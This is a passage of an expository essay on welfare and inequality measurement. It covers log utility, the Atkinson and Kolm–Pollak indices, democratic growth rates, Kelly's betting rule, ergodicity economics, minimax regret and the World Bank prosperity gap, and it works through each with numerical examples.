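The MLD turns the product of size and equality into a sum, because the average log is the log of the mean minus the MLD. Moving from P to Q lowers the log of the mean by 0.140 and the MLD by 0.168, so the average log rises by 0.028, which is again Q's lead over P.

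The measure can also be divided into inequality within groups and inequality between them. Fine sets out Anthony Shorrocks's 1980 result on which inequality measures divide this way. The part within groups is a weighted sum of each group's own inequality, and the part between them is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's mean. For most scale-invariant measures of this kind, the weights depend on how rich each group is, but for the MLD they are the groups' population shares.

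Suppose two people in a poor region have incomes of 5 and 15, and two people in a rich region have 50 and 150. The MLD is 0.144 within each region and 0.553 between them, which adds up to 0.697 for all four people. Equalising incomes within both regions would remove about a fifth of this total. The Atkinson index is not additive in this way, but at ε = 1 the corresponding equality factors multiply, so the overall factor is 0.866 (within regions) × 0.575 (between regions) = 0.498.

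### Totals, gains and zeros

All these results require the outcomes to be total levels. Under Bernoulli's rule, the gambler adds each possible gain to his existing fortune before multiplying, and skipping that step can reverse a choice. Suppose everyone already has 100 and the figures for P and Q are additions to it, so the outcomes are 108 and 230 under P, and 110 and 210 under Q. The EDEs are 157.6 and 152.0, so P is now better by 3.7%. Under log utility, multiplying every outcome by the same baseline leaves welfare differences unchanged, but adding the same baseline to every outcome can change them.

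The outcomes must also be positive, because zero has no logarithm. As one outcome approaches zero, so does the geometric mean, however large the others are. An even chance of 130 or almost nothing is therefore about as bad as almost nothing for certain. Bernoulli accepted this for gamblers, writing that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however much he could win.

Bernoulli defined wealth to include earning power, so that people in ordinary circumstances would not have zero wealth. A beggar who collects ten ducats a year would probably refuse fifty to give up begging permanently, so Bernoulli counted his wealth as more than fifty ducats, even if he had no money. A planner using annual income data can still encounter zeros, because a household living on savings may record no income that year.

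## Welfare ratios as growth rates

A ratio of EDEs can compare a country with itself in another year as easily as it compares two policies. If the geometric mean of a country's incomes rises from 30 to 30.6, the gain under log utility is worth as much as a 2% rise in everyone's income, and that 2% is a growth rate. Differences between policies become differences between growth rates in the same way. Suppose two policies start from the same incomes, and the geometric mean then grows at rate a under policy A and rate b under policy B. After T years,

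EDE of A ÷ EDE of B = exp((a − b) × T)

The rates a and b are log changes per year. If a is 2% and b is 1.5%, the ratio after 30 years is exp(0.15), or about 1.16.

### Whose growth counts

News reports of economic growth usually refer to gross domestic product (GDP), and growth in GDP per head is growth in the arithmetic mean of income. The economists Aitken and Weale show how this measure can mislead with an example of ten households. Nine have an income of £10 and the tenth has £100. Over the next year the tenth household's income rises by 10% and the others' incomes stay the same. Total income rises from £190 to £200, so the mean grows by 5.3%, but the average of the ten households' growth rates is only 1%.

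The growth rate of the mean is also an average of the households' growth rates, but it weights each household by its share of total income. The rich household has 52.6% of the total, and 52.6% of 10% is 5.3%. Economists call this kind of average plutocratic and the equally weighted kind democratic.

The growth rate of the geometric mean is the democratic average, provided that everyone's growth is a log change. The log of the geometric mean is the average log, and a difference between two averages is the average of the differences:

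average log at the end − average log at the start = average of log(own income at the end ÷ own income at the start)

In the example, a 10% rise for one household is a log change of 0.095. Averaged over ten households, the change is 0.0095, so the geometric mean rises by 0.96%, from £12.59 to £12.71. This is slightly less than the 1% that Aitken and Weale get by averaging ordinary percentages.

Other values of ε give other weights. For small changes, the growth rate of the EDE is an average of individual growth rates in which each person's weight is proportional to their income raised to the power 1 − ε. For the ten households this gives:

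| ε | Weight of the rich household | Growth of the EDE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 26.0% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Equal weights therefore look neutral, but they are the weights of a planner with an ε of exactly 1.

Like any ratio of EDEs, the democratic average need not equal the change that any household experiences. None of the ten households has growth of 1%, and the median household has zero growth.

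The mean log deviation (MLD) is the log of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean, so it changes by exactly the difference between their growth rates. Here it rises from 0.412 to 0.453 because the arithmetic mean grew faster.

### Changing places

Swapping two people's incomes leaves the EDE unchanged, so the growth of the geometric mean depends only on the initial and final income distributions. Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 40, and a year later the incomes are 12 and 40. The poorer person may have moved up to 12, or to 40 while the richer one fell to 12. In both cases, the log changes average 0.091 and the geometric mean rises from 20 to 21.9.

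The average log change in income doesn't depend on which starting income is paired with which final income, because the two enter the sum separately. Adamou, Berman and Peters (2020) point out in *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy* that averaging individual growth rates directly requires panel data, which follow the same people over time and are hard to obtain, whereas geometric means can be compared using two separate surveys, one at the start and one at the end.

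This also means that the measure contains no information about mobility. Whatever the value of ε, it cannot show whether the poor of one year are still the poor of the next. Over several decades, births, deaths and migration also replace much of a population, so many people have an income at only one of the two dates. The two geometric means are still comparable, but the phrase "the average of everyone's growth" is no longer literally true.

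### Random multiplicative growth

The gap between the two growth rates can widen even if everyone has the same prospects. In a model that goes back to Robert Gibrat in 1931, each person's income is multiplied every year by a random factor drawn from the same distribution for rich and poor.

If an income of 100 rises by 20% one year and falls by 20% the next, it goes to 120 and then to 96, a loss of 4% over two years, even though the two percentages average zero. With a swing of σ instead of 20%, the income is multiplied by (1 + σ)(1 − σ) = 1 − σ², a loss of about σ²/2 a year. In a large population where rises and falls are equally likely each year, the arithmetic mean stays at 100, because the people who rise twice, to 144, make up for those who fall twice, to 64, and those who end at 96. The geometric mean falls to 96.

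Adamou and colleagues use the continuous version of this model, geometric Brownian motion, which has two parameters. The drift μ is the average proportional growth per year, and the volatility σ is the size of the random shocks. Log income then rises by μ − σ²/2 a year on average, and if everyone starts with the same income its variance after t years is σ²t. So

growth rate of the mean = μ

growth rate of the geometric mean = μ − σ²/2

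yearly rise in the MLD = σ²/2

The simulation sets μ at 5% and σ at 20%, so the geometric mean grows at 3%. Everyone starts at $10,000 a year. After 30 years mean income would be about $44,800 and the geometric mean about $24,600. Incomes would be lognormal, so the geometric mean would also be the median, and only 29% of people would have more than the mean. Luck alone would have raised the MLD from zero to 0.6, which corresponds to an Atkinson index of 0.45 at ε = 1.

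In the model, the MLD grows without limit because nobody pays taxes, receives a pension or interacts with anyone else. Adamou and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the model as a starting point rather than a full description.

They also make a stronger claim, that μ − σ²/2 is the growth rate each individual achieves in the long run. This is true in the model, but convergence is very slow. Over t years, a person's average growth rate has a standard deviation of σ/√t. With σ at 20% and t at 30 years, that is 3.7 percentage points, which is more than the long-run growth rate of 3%, and 95% of people would have average growth of between about −4% and 10% a year. The standard deviation would take 1,600 years to fall to half a percentage point. Over an ordinary lifespan, the growth rate of the geometric mean is the centre of a wide range of possible results.

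### The United States and France

Adamou and colleagues used data from the World Inequality Database to measure both growth rates for the United States and France over about fifty years. In the United States, the geometric mean grew by 16% between 1966 and 1980, while the mean grew by 13%. From 1980 to 2014, the geometric mean grew by only 20%, compared with 40% for the mean.

Over those 34 years the mean grew by about 1% a year and the geometric mean by a little over 0.5%. The MLD rose by log(1.4 ÷ 1.2), or 0.154, so the equality factor in the EDE fell by 14%. In log terms, rising inequality cancelled just under half of the growth in the mean. A planner with a lower ε would deduct less for the same changes in income.

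In France the two rates stayed close, and the gap between the means has been roughly stable since 1970. Adamou and colleagues conclude that random multiplicative growth may be the wrong model for France, where the forces that pull incomes together may be stronger or the forces that push them apart may be weaker.

All these figures leave out the poorest tenth of incomes in every year. The 20% for the United States therefore describes only the upper nine tenths of the distribution, although Adamou and colleagues call the growth of the geometric mean a "one person, one vote" measure. They dropped the lowest incomes because the geometric mean is sensitive to errors in measuring them, and its measured growth changed rapidly as they moved the cut-off from the first percentile to the tenth. They found the same contrast between the two countries without the cut.

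### Use in statistics

Adamou and colleagues trace the distinction between the two growth rates to *Redistribution with Growth*, a 1974 book by Hollis Chenery, Montek Ahluwalia and three co-authors. Chenery and Ahluwalia wanted a single indicator of a developing country's performance and considered several ways to weight the growth rates of the five income quintiles. An equally weighted average of these rates is close to the growth rate of the geometric mean, but it misses changes in inequality within a quintile. If the poorest people in the bottom fifth lose exactly what the others in that fifth gain, the quintile's average income stays the same but the geometric mean falls.

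Aitken and Weale have gone furthest in turning the idea into a regular statistic, and their slides for *A Democratic Measure of National Income Growth* state that the measure captures welfare under logarithmic utility. They had to justify applying the logarithm to income, since people get immediate welfare only from what they consume. They value each pound saved at the marginal utility of consumption, which under log utility is one divided by consumption. A household that consumes 90 and saves 10 then has a utility of log 90 + 10/90, or 4.611. The log of its whole income of 100 is 4.605, so the log of income is a good first approximation.

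A household's real growth is its money growth minus its own inflation, so average real growth across households depends on the average of their inflation rates. An ordinary consumer price index doesn't measure that average, because it weights each product by its share of total spending, which gives the most influence to households that spend the most. Suppose a poor household spends £5 of its £10 on food and a rich one £9 of its £90. Food is 14% of their total spending but 30% of the average household's budget. If food prices rise by 10% and other prices stay the same, inflation is 1.4% by the first weighting and 3% by the second. Sig Prais proposed the second kind of index, called a democratic index, in 1959, and it is the right one to use with the geometric mean.

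Aitken and Weale's *A Democratic Measure of Household Income Growth* (2018) puts democratic growth in Britain at 0.20% a year between 2005/6 and 2015/6, after adjusting for prices and household size. The plutocratic rate was 0.52%. The cumulative rises over the decade were about 2% and 5%.

Aitken and Weale's later work covers all of national income and finds the opposite order, with democratic growth 0.1% a year faster than plutocratic growth between 2006 and 2017. This may be partly because national income includes much that household surveys miss. They allocated companies' undistributed profits to households in line with the dividends they received, and divided most public services equally after adjusting for household size. They divided even health care equally, on the grounds that treatment at best restores sick people to the position of those who never needed it.

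According to *Democratic measures of income growth and other indicators of welfare*, a project description from the British research centre ESCoE, the geometric mean of money incomes grew "materially" faster than the arithmetic mean. Switching to the democratic price index reduced the lead to 0.1%, so inflation must have been higher for the average household than for the average pound spent. The two British results overlap for most of a decade but point in opposite directions. A published rate of democratic growth is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which incomes and prices it uses.

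The French statistics office, INSEE, has adopted the idea as an indicator of "balanced growth". It announced the indicator in November 2024 in *Growth, climate sustainability, redistribution*, a post introducing its "augmented" national accounts, and described it as experimental. INSEE acknowledged that the result depends on conventions, including the choice of weights. Sébastien Roux of INSEE, quoted in ESCoE's *Developing democratic measures of income growth*, said the indicator derives directly from the British work.

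Blanchet and Fleurbaey (2026), in *Dépasser ou compléter le PIB*, illustrate balanced growth with a country where 1% of people receive half of GDP. If their incomes grow by 10% and everyone else's do not change, GDP per head grows by 5% and balanced growth is 0.1%. Blanchet and Fleurbaey see the single figure mainly as a reason to look at growth at each level of income. The summary of the latest edition of the augmented accounts, INSEE's *Beyond GDP National accounts* (29 May 2026), lists accounts of greenhouse gas emissions and of household income, consumption and savings, but does not mention balanced growth.

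INSEE's household accounts show how much the weights can matter. INSEE reported in April 2026 that household purchasing power, including benefits in kind, rose by 0.4% on average in 2023. It fell by 2.8% for the poorest fifth and rose by 2.7% for the richest fifth. With equal weights, those two changes would almost cancel out. In the 0.4% average, the richest fifth's change has about two and a half times the weight of the poorest fifth's, because the richest fifth's income is about two and a half times as large.

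In the same accounts, the geometric mean depends strongly on how income is defined. The geometric mean of INSEE's average incomes for each tenth of the population is 26% below the arithmetic mean before taxes and benefits. The shortfall drops to 12% after taxes and cash benefits, and to 6% when health care, education and other benefits in kind are also included. These figures do not reflect inequality within each tenth.

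The most widely published use of the logarithmic case is the inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme introduced in 2010. The ordinary index combines a country's health, education and income. For the adjusted version, the Programme calculates Atkinson's index with ε = 1 for each component, multiplies the component by an equality factor of one minus that index, and takes the geometric mean of the three results. If the equality factor for income falls by 5% and nothing else changes, the adjusted index falls by about 1.7%.

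The method adds one year to everyone's schooling before measuring inequality in education, because some people have had none and the logarithm of zero is undefined. It also treats the components separately, so it cannot show whether people with low incomes also tend to die young. Blanchet and Fleurbaey make the more basic objection that the Human Development Index, by combining income with life expectancy, puts an implicit price on a year of life. The formula determines that price, so there is no reason to expect it to match anyone's preferences.

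### Kelly's rule and Samuelson's objection

Everything so far assumes log utility and derives growth rates from it. Some writers have argued in the other direction, that anyone who cares about long-run growth must use the logarithm, whatever they think about the value of money. If they were right, the planner would have a reason to set ε = 1 that did not depend on a value judgement.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, published the best-known version in 1956. Suppose a bettor can stake any fraction of their wealth, at even money, on a coin that lands in their favour 60% of the time. Staking everything makes mean wealth grow fastest, by 20% a round. But all of that wealth comes from the case in which the bettor wins every round. After 20 rounds the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000, and in every other case the bettor has nothing.

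Kelly looked instead at the growth rate of wealth over many rounds. If the bettor stakes a fraction f each time, each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, so the average log change per round is

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest, at about 2% a round, when the bettor stakes 20% of their wealth each time. By the law of large numbers, the share of wins approaches 60% as the rounds go by, so a bettor who stakes 20% will almost certainly end up richer than one who keeps to any other fraction. Henry Latané made a similar case for investors in 1959, recommending the portfolio whose returns have the highest geometric mean.

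Kelly wrote that the logarithm arose because logs add up over repeated bets, and that it had nothing to do with the value the gambler attached to money.

Paul Samuelson attacked the stronger reading in 1971 and again in 1979. He objected that a bettor who will almost certainly end up ahead does not necessarily have higher expected utility. The probability of being ahead does not measure how far ahead or behind the bettor is, and a rare result can matter a great deal if it is large enough.

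With the coin, for example, a bettor with square-root utility (ε = 0.5) maximizes expected utility by staking 38.5%, whether there are ten rounds to go or a thousand. The table compares this bolder bettor with one who follows Kelly's rule. The last column gives the certainty equivalent of each stake under square-root utility.

| Rounds | Chance that Kelly's bettor ends up richer | Certainty equivalent of the bolder stake ÷ that of Kelly's |
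|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 82% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | about 11,700 |

As the game gets longer, Kelly's bettor becomes almost certain to end up richer than the bolder bettor. Yet switching to Kelly's rule becomes worse and worse by the bolder bettor's own utility function. In the rare cases with unusually many wins, the bolder stake produces enormous wealth, and square-root utility still gives that wealth a lot of weight.

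More cautious people would find Kelly's stake of 20% too large. At ε = 2, the certainty equivalent of staking 20% is the bettor's starting wealth, however many rounds there are. The bettor would therefore be indifferent between following Kelly's rule for a hundred rounds and not playing, even though the rule leaves them richer about 82% of the time. They would do better to stake about 10%, which has a certainty equivalent of 2.8 times their starting wealth after a hundred rounds.

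Samuelson is right that the law of large numbers describes only what will probably happen, and that judging how good that would be requires a utility function. Kelly's rule is still a sensible choice for someone who wants to be ahead of other bettors after many rounds. But few people would give a planner that aim, because the population also includes those who end up far behind.

### Ergodicity economics

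Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory who co-wrote *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy*, has revived the long-run argument as ergodicity economics. A process is ergodic if its average over many parallel copies equals the average along one copy over a long time. Wealth that grows by random multiplication is not ergodic, since the average over copies grows at μ but a single copy grows at μ − σ²/2 in the long run. Peters argued in *Nature Physics* in 2019 that economists had wrongly relied on the average over copies, when a person lives through only one. He thinks people should maximise the growth of their wealth over time, and that they are often doing so when they appear risk-averse.

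Adamou and colleagues look for a transformation of income whose changes don't depend on the current level of income. When income grows multiplicatively, that transformation is the logarithm, which turns equal percentage changes into equal absolute changes. On this view, the logarithm comes from how income grows and has nothing to do with psychology or ethics.

Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in the same journal in 2020 that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. It applies to a choice someone faces only once, where there is no long run to average over. In 2023, the economist Alexis Akira Toda called ergodicity economics pseudoscience because, in his view, it had produced no testable implications.

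Toda's charge seems too strong. The theory implies that people should take less risk when gambles multiply their wealth than when they add to it, and a small experiment in Copenhagen, published in 2021, found that participants' choices shifted in this direction. But this evidence about how people choose does not answer Samuelson's objection. Someone with square-root utility who understands that they live through only one future can still prefer the riskier stake.

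The argument has a further weakness as a basis for comparing how income is distributed across people. Adamou and colleagues note that the transformation depends on how incomes change. If random shocks added or removed fixed amounts of money regardless of income, the right transformation would be linear. A planner who followed the theory would then have to set ε at 0 and ignore inequality, even if incomes were the same as before. In France, where Adamou and colleagues doubt that multiplicative growth is the right model, the planner would have less reason to use the logarithm than in the United States. It is hard to see why the statistical pattern of income shocks should decide how much a unit of income is worth to a poor person compared with a rich one.

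## Relative and absolute criteria compared

Growth rates and ratios of EDEs are relative measures, but a planner could use amounts of money instead. Economists use "relative" and "absolute" for three different choices: how to report a gain, which across-the-board changes in income should leave a comparison unaffected, and how to measure a policy's shortfall, or regret, when nobody can agree on probabilities. A planner can choose differently in each case, for example by measuring inequality in relative terms and regret in money.

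### Reporting a gain

When two policies are alternatives for the same population, it cannot affect the choice whether their welfare is compared as a ratio or as a difference, because whenever the ratio of two positive numbers is above 1, their difference is above 0. For example, Q's 2.8% lead under log utility is also a lead of 0.92 thousand per head.

Relative and absolute criteria can rank gains from different starting points differently. Suppose that one reform raises the EDE of a poor region from 1,000 to 1,100, and another raises the EDE of an equally populous rich region from 20,000 to 21,000. The poor region gains 10% and the rich one 5%, but in money the rich region gains ten times as much per head. If both reforms go ahead, the gap between the regions narrows as a ratio, from 20 to 19.1, but widens in money, from 19,000 to 19,900. *unequal inequalities revisited* (2017), a post on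 the Developing Economics blog, raises this issue about the claim that Indian output per person is "catching up".

A planner responsible for both regions who can afford only one reform should compare the EDEs of the combined population. Under log utility, the poor region's reform raises that EDE by 4.9%, and the rich region's reform raises it by 2.5%. The rich region's reform is better at ε = 0.5, and the ranking switches at an ε of about 0.77. Ranking the reforms by percentage gains implicitly sets ε at 1 between the regions, while ranking them by money gains implicitly sets it at 0.

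A ratio per head also ignores how many people gain. Under log utility, weighting each group by its numbers corrects this:

log change in the whole population's EDE = sum of (population share × log change in the group's EDE)

In a country of 10 million, a reform that raises the EDE of a district of 10,000 people by 10% raises the national EDE by about 0.01%. A reform that raises the EDE of a city of a million by 5% raises it by 0.49%, roughly fifty times as much. Money gains per head must also be adjusted for population, by multiplying them by the number of people to get the total gain.

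### Multiplying incomes or adding to them

Scale invariance left Atkinson with powers and the logarithm. A planner could instead require that equally good distributions stay equally good when everyone gains the same sum, k. The ratio of marginal utilities then has to survive the addition:

U′(x + k) ÷ U′(y + k) = U′(x) ÷ U′(y), for every k

Cross-multiplying, differentiating with respect to k and then setting k to 0 shows that U″ ÷ U′ must be the same at every income. Call this constant −κ. If κ is above zero, utility is −exp(−κx), up to the usual scale and constant, and the EDE is

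EDE = −(1/κ) × log(p₁ × exp(−κx₁) + p₂ × exp(−κx₂) + …)

The absolute counterpart to Atkinson's EDE is the Kolm–Pollak EDE, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) compares the two invariances. Doubling every income doubles Atkinson's EDE, and giving everyone 5 more raises the Kolm–Pollak EDE by 5. The Kolm–Pollak measure of inequality is the mean minus the EDE, so it is an amount of money rather than a share.

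The table compares P and Q under log utility and under the Kolm–Pollak EDE (κ = 0.01). It then repeats the comparison with all outcomes multiplied by four, and again with 100 added to each original outcome.

| Outcomes | Log EDE of P | Log EDE of Q | Kolm–Pollak EDE of P | Kolm–Pollak EDE of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
| Four times as high | 129.0 | 132.7 | 100.6 | 107.5 |
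| 100 higher | 157.6 | 152.0 | 151.4 | 148.0 |

The Kolm–Pollak planner initially chooses P and switches to Q when everyone is four times as rich. The log planner chooses Q in both cases, but switches to P when everyone has 100 more.

Exponential utility has the same curvature at an income of x as a power function with ε = κx. If κ is 0.01, ε is 0.1 at an income of 10, 1 at 100 and 4 at 400. In Atkinson's terms, the planner therefore becomes more averse to inequality as the country grows richer. The weights can also become extreme. With the same κ, an extra unit of income counts about 22,000 times as much for someone with 10 as for someone with 1,010, compared with 101 times under log utility.

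Because κx must be a pure number, κ has a unit. A planner who switches from thousands to single units of currency must divide κ by 1,000, and one who uses current prices must adjust it for inflation every year. The best practical argument for a relative criterion is that ε has no unit, so a planner can apply the same standard to a village and a continent, or to incomes a century apart. If a faulty price index overstates every outcome by 10%, the ratio of Q's EDE to P's is still correct under log utility, but a Kolm–Pollak planner may choose the wrong policy.

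Researchers who apply the Kolm–Pollak EDE to distances face the same problem. *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States* (2024) uses it to measure, in metres, how far city residents live from a supermarket. The study sets inequality aversion at −1, negative because longer distances are worse, and multiplies it by a factor calculated from the data to get κ. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) describes the result as the average distance plus a penalty for unequal access. The scaling makes sense, but it makes the measure less absolute. If every distance doubled and the planner recalculated κ, κ would halve and the EDE would double, just as Atkinson's would.

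### Kolm's left and right

Kolm treated the choice between the two invariances as an ethical one. In 1976 he cited French trade unionists who felt that equal percentage pay rises had increased inequality in their industry. A 10% rise gives 100 to a worker on 1,000 and 1,000 to a manager on 10,000, so the gap between them grows from 9,000 to 9,900. People who object to this want what Kolm called a "leftist" inequality measure, which stays the same when everyone gains the same sum.

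He called scale-invariant measures "rightist". They treat inequality as a matter of shares, and a 10% rise for everyone leaves each person's share of the total unchanged. Developing Economics reports a counterexample to purely absolute measures from the economist S. Subramanian. One person has nothing and another has $1 million. If each receives $1 million, the gap between them stays the same, but most people would consider the second situation less unequal than the first.

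Kolm's political labels fit rising incomes better than falling ones. If the worker and the manager each lose 500, the worker loses half of their income and the manager 5%. A leftist measure shows no change in inequality, and a rightist one shows an increase.

According to *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, most researchers favour the relative view, although Kolm also proposed "centrist" measures between relative and absolute ones. The public may be less sure, since Harrison and Seidl, among others, found in the 1990s that people tend to see more inequality when all incomes rise in the same proportion. The two counterexamples are both persuasive but support opposite views, so I do not expect either invariance to hold exactly in most people's judgements.

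### Ignoring unrelated risks

A recent argument for absolute criteria is based on risk. Suppose that people also have a separate income that pays 10 or 30 with equal probability, whichever future comes and whichever policy the planner chooses. Including this income, which seems irrelevant to the choice between P and Q, makes a log planner switch from Q to P, with EDEs of 62.6 for P and 60.5 for Q. For a Kolm–Pollak planner with κ = 0.01, it raises both EDEs by 19.5, so P's lead stays at 3.5.

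Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, identifies which planners can ignore independent background risks of this kind. Whitmeyer also requires that the planner's valuation depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes and never fall when outcomes improve. Mu and colleagues had already proved that, under these conditions, the certainty equivalent for a single quantity such as income must be a Kolm–Pollak equivalent or an average of several with different values of κ. κ can be zero, which gives the mean, or negative, which expresses a taste for risk. Whitmeyer extends the result to policies that affect several groups. The planner combines the groups' payoffs into one total using welfare weights, finds its Kolm–Pollak equivalent, and may average the results over several sets of weights and values of κ.

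Adding the same sum to all outcomes never changes how a planner in this class ranks policies, so the log planner does not belong to it. This condition is attractive to a ministry that wants to assess a flood defence without modelling everything else that could affect people's incomes. But it requires the planner to treat an even chance of gaining or losing 5 as equally costly for someone with 10 and someone with 10,000. This conflicts with Bernoulli's judgement about the pauper and the rich man, and for large risks to poor people, that judgement seems much harder to give up than the convenience of ignoring background risk.

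### Planning without agreed probabilities

Sometimes a planner has only a range for each probability. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described warming of more than 2°C as "likely" in one medium-emissions scenario, meaning that its probability was between 66% and 100%. Suppose that a planner knows only that the chance of the poor future is between 30% and 70%. P has the higher mean whenever this chance is below 91%, and therefore throughout the range. Under log utility, P is better below 43% and Q is better above it, so the planner cannot tell from the range alone which policy is better.

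Charles Manski has spent more than twenty years on problems of this kind. The framework in Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, has three ingredients: the feasible policies, the futures that the planner considers possible, and a welfare function that gives the value of each policy in each future. The planner discards dominated policies and then needs a rule for choosing among the rest. One option is maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst outcome. Manski mostly uses minimax regret instead. The regret of a policy in a given future is

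regret = welfare of the best feasible policy in that future − welfare of the chosen policy in that future

The planner finds each policy's largest regret over all the futures and picks the policy for which it is smallest. For P and Q, the shortfall looks like this as an amount of money and as a ratio:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Money regret, poor future | 2 | 0 |
| Money regret, rich future | 0 | 20 |
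| Best outcome ÷ own outcome, poor future | 1.25 | 1 |
| Best outcome ÷ own outcome, rich future | 1 | 1.18 |

Measured in money, the largest regret is 2 for P and 20 for Q, so the planner chooses P. Measured as a ratio, it is 1.25 for P and 1.18 for Q, so the planner chooses Q. A planner who measures welfare in logs also chooses Q, because a difference between logs is the log of a ratio. The largest regrets in log utility are 0.223 for P and 0.167 for Q, the logs of the two ratios.

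Minimax regret therefore requires no probabilities, but the planner must still choose ε. With just two policies and two futures, it always gives the same answer as expected utility with equal probabilities, so the ranking of P and Q reverses at the same ε, about 0.89. The two methods can disagree when there are more futures. If the planner divides the rich future into three versions with identical outcomes and gives all four futures equal probability, expected log utility favours P. The largest regrets do not change, so minimax regret still favours Q. This stability is an advantage when the list of futures is somewhat arbitrary.

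Maximin does not depend on ε because, as Manski notes, it uses only the order of the outcomes. It selects Q on any scale because Q's worst outcome of 10 is higher than P's of 8, and it would still do so if P's outcome in the rich future were a million. Manski prefers regret because it measures how much the planner loses by not knowing the true future, and a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every future.

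### Splitting the population

The choice of scale matters even more when the planner can divide people between policies, as doctors can give different treatments to similar patients. Manski shows that with two treatments and average welfare, a planner who minimises the largest regret always uses both if either could be better. Each treatment's share is its largest possible advantage over the other, divided by the sum of the two largest advantages. A planner who maximises expected welfare gives everyone the same treatment, except in a tie.

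Suppose the planner can split the population between P and Q. Measured in money, Q's largest advantage is 2 and P's is 20, so the planner puts 2/22 of the population, or 9%, under Q. Measured in logs, the advantages are 0.223 and 0.167, and Q's share rises to 57%. Manski also considers a planner who takes the log of average welfare in each future. For P and Q, equalising that planner's largest regrets in the two futures also puts about 57% of the population under Q.

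Manski has applied minimax regret to vaccination, taxation, climate policy and medical trials. In an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19, 19 of the 99 patients given the drugs died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 given standard care alone. The researchers reported no benefit because the difference was not statistically significant. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov compared requiring statistical significance with choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial. They found that, for a trial of this design, the second rule had a far smaller maximum regret.

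The absolute form suits this case, where regret is a difference in death rates. The death rates were 25.0% and 19.2%, a ratio of 1.30, while the survival rates were 75.0% and 80.8%, a ratio of 1.08. The ratio depends on whether the planner counts deaths or survivors, but the difference is 5.8 percentage points either way.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) gives another reason to keep regret in absolute units. If a government had to compensate everyone it assigned to the wrong policy, the largest regret would be the most it could have to pay. Opocher admits that this amount may not be a real quantity, since the outcome may have no price and it may be impossible to identify who was assigned the wrong policy. The same review finds that minimax is the most widely used approach in the theory of policy choice that followed Manski's 2004 work. It also reports the common complaint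 that the worst case can be a state of the world that hardly anyone would find plausible.

An older objection, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the decision. Adding a policy R that gives 40 in the poor future and 5 in the rich one raises the best outcome in the poor future to 40. The largest money regret is then 32 for P, 30 for Q and 125 for R, so the planner rejects R but switches from P to Q because R was available. Using ratios doesn't prevent this. A policy that gives 1 in the poor future and 400 in the rich one would make a planner who uses ratios switch from Q to P.

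Manski replies that consistency across different lists of policies is not valuable in itself, and that minimax regret never forces the planner to adopt a dominated policy. This is a fair answer for a planner with a fixed list, but it is less reassuring in politics, where someone who wants Q could get it chosen by proposing R.

### Atkinson's construction applied to regret

Regret can also differ between groups in a single future. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, a paper first circulated in 2025, apply Atkinson's method to this spread. They define the equally distributed equivalent of regret as

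EDE of regret = (average of regret^α)^(1/α)

This is Atkinson's formula with α in place of 1 − ε. Because regret is bad, α is at least 1, and higher values give more weight to the groups with the largest regrets. At α = 1 the planner considers only mean regret, and in the limit as α goes to infinity, only the worst-off group's regret.

Their example is a German mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents. Those of low socioeconomic status benefited, while those of higher status lost out, perhaps because mentoring displaced time with their parents. Suppose that the planner may not select by status, and can only decide what fraction of all the adolescents to mentor at random. Kitagawa and colleagues calculate the regrets on an index of labour-market prospects:

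| Share mentored | Regret, low status | Regret, higher status | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Mentoring everyone gives the lowest mean regret and is best at α = 1. The best share to mentor is 88% at α = 2 and 82% at α = 3.

The index of regret inequality is relative, since doubling every regret leaves it unchanged, but each regret is an absolute difference in welfare that does not depend on how well off the group is to begin with. Kitagawa and colleagues point out that inequality of welfare can be low while inequality of regret is high, and they recommend their measure to planners who mainly want each group to reach its potential. In the mentoring example, reducing the share to 88% withholds help from some low-status adolescents to spare higher-status ones a loss. If the low-status group has the worse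 prospects, a planner who applied Atkinson's measure to outcomes instead of regrets would have more reason to mentor everyone.

### The prosperity gap

The World Bank tracks shared prosperity with the prosperity gap, which averages ratios directly. The Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction* describes the gap as the average factor by which people's incomes would have to rise to reach a standard of $28 a day. Someone on $14 needs to double their income and someone on $7 needs to quadruple it, so the gap for the two of them is 3.

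Averaging ratios led to a contradiction when X and Y were each 25% better than the other. The prosperity gap avoids it by keeping one fixed standard, z, on top of every fraction:

prosperity gap = average of (z ÷ income) = z ÷ harmonic mean of incomes

The harmonic mean is Atkinson's EDE at ε = 2, so the gap, which is the average of z ÷ income, equals the standard z divided by that EDE. With a standard of 28 and incomes of 14 and 7, the EDE is 9.33 and the gap is 3. Changing z multiplies every country's gap by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Averaging income ÷ z instead can change the ranking, because that average depends only on mean income. Choosing between the two averages is therefore a choice between ε = 2 and ε = 0, and the average log ratio corresponds to ε = 1.

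The World Bank puts the global gap at nearly 13 in 1981 and 4.5 in 2026, so the EDE of the world's incomes at ε = 2 rose from a little over $2 a day to about $6.20. An earlier World Bank post, *The prosperity gap*, used a standard of $25 and found that the gap fell by 2.7% a year between 1990 and 2019. Growth in mean income accounted for 1.5 percentage points of this and falling inequality for the other 1.2.

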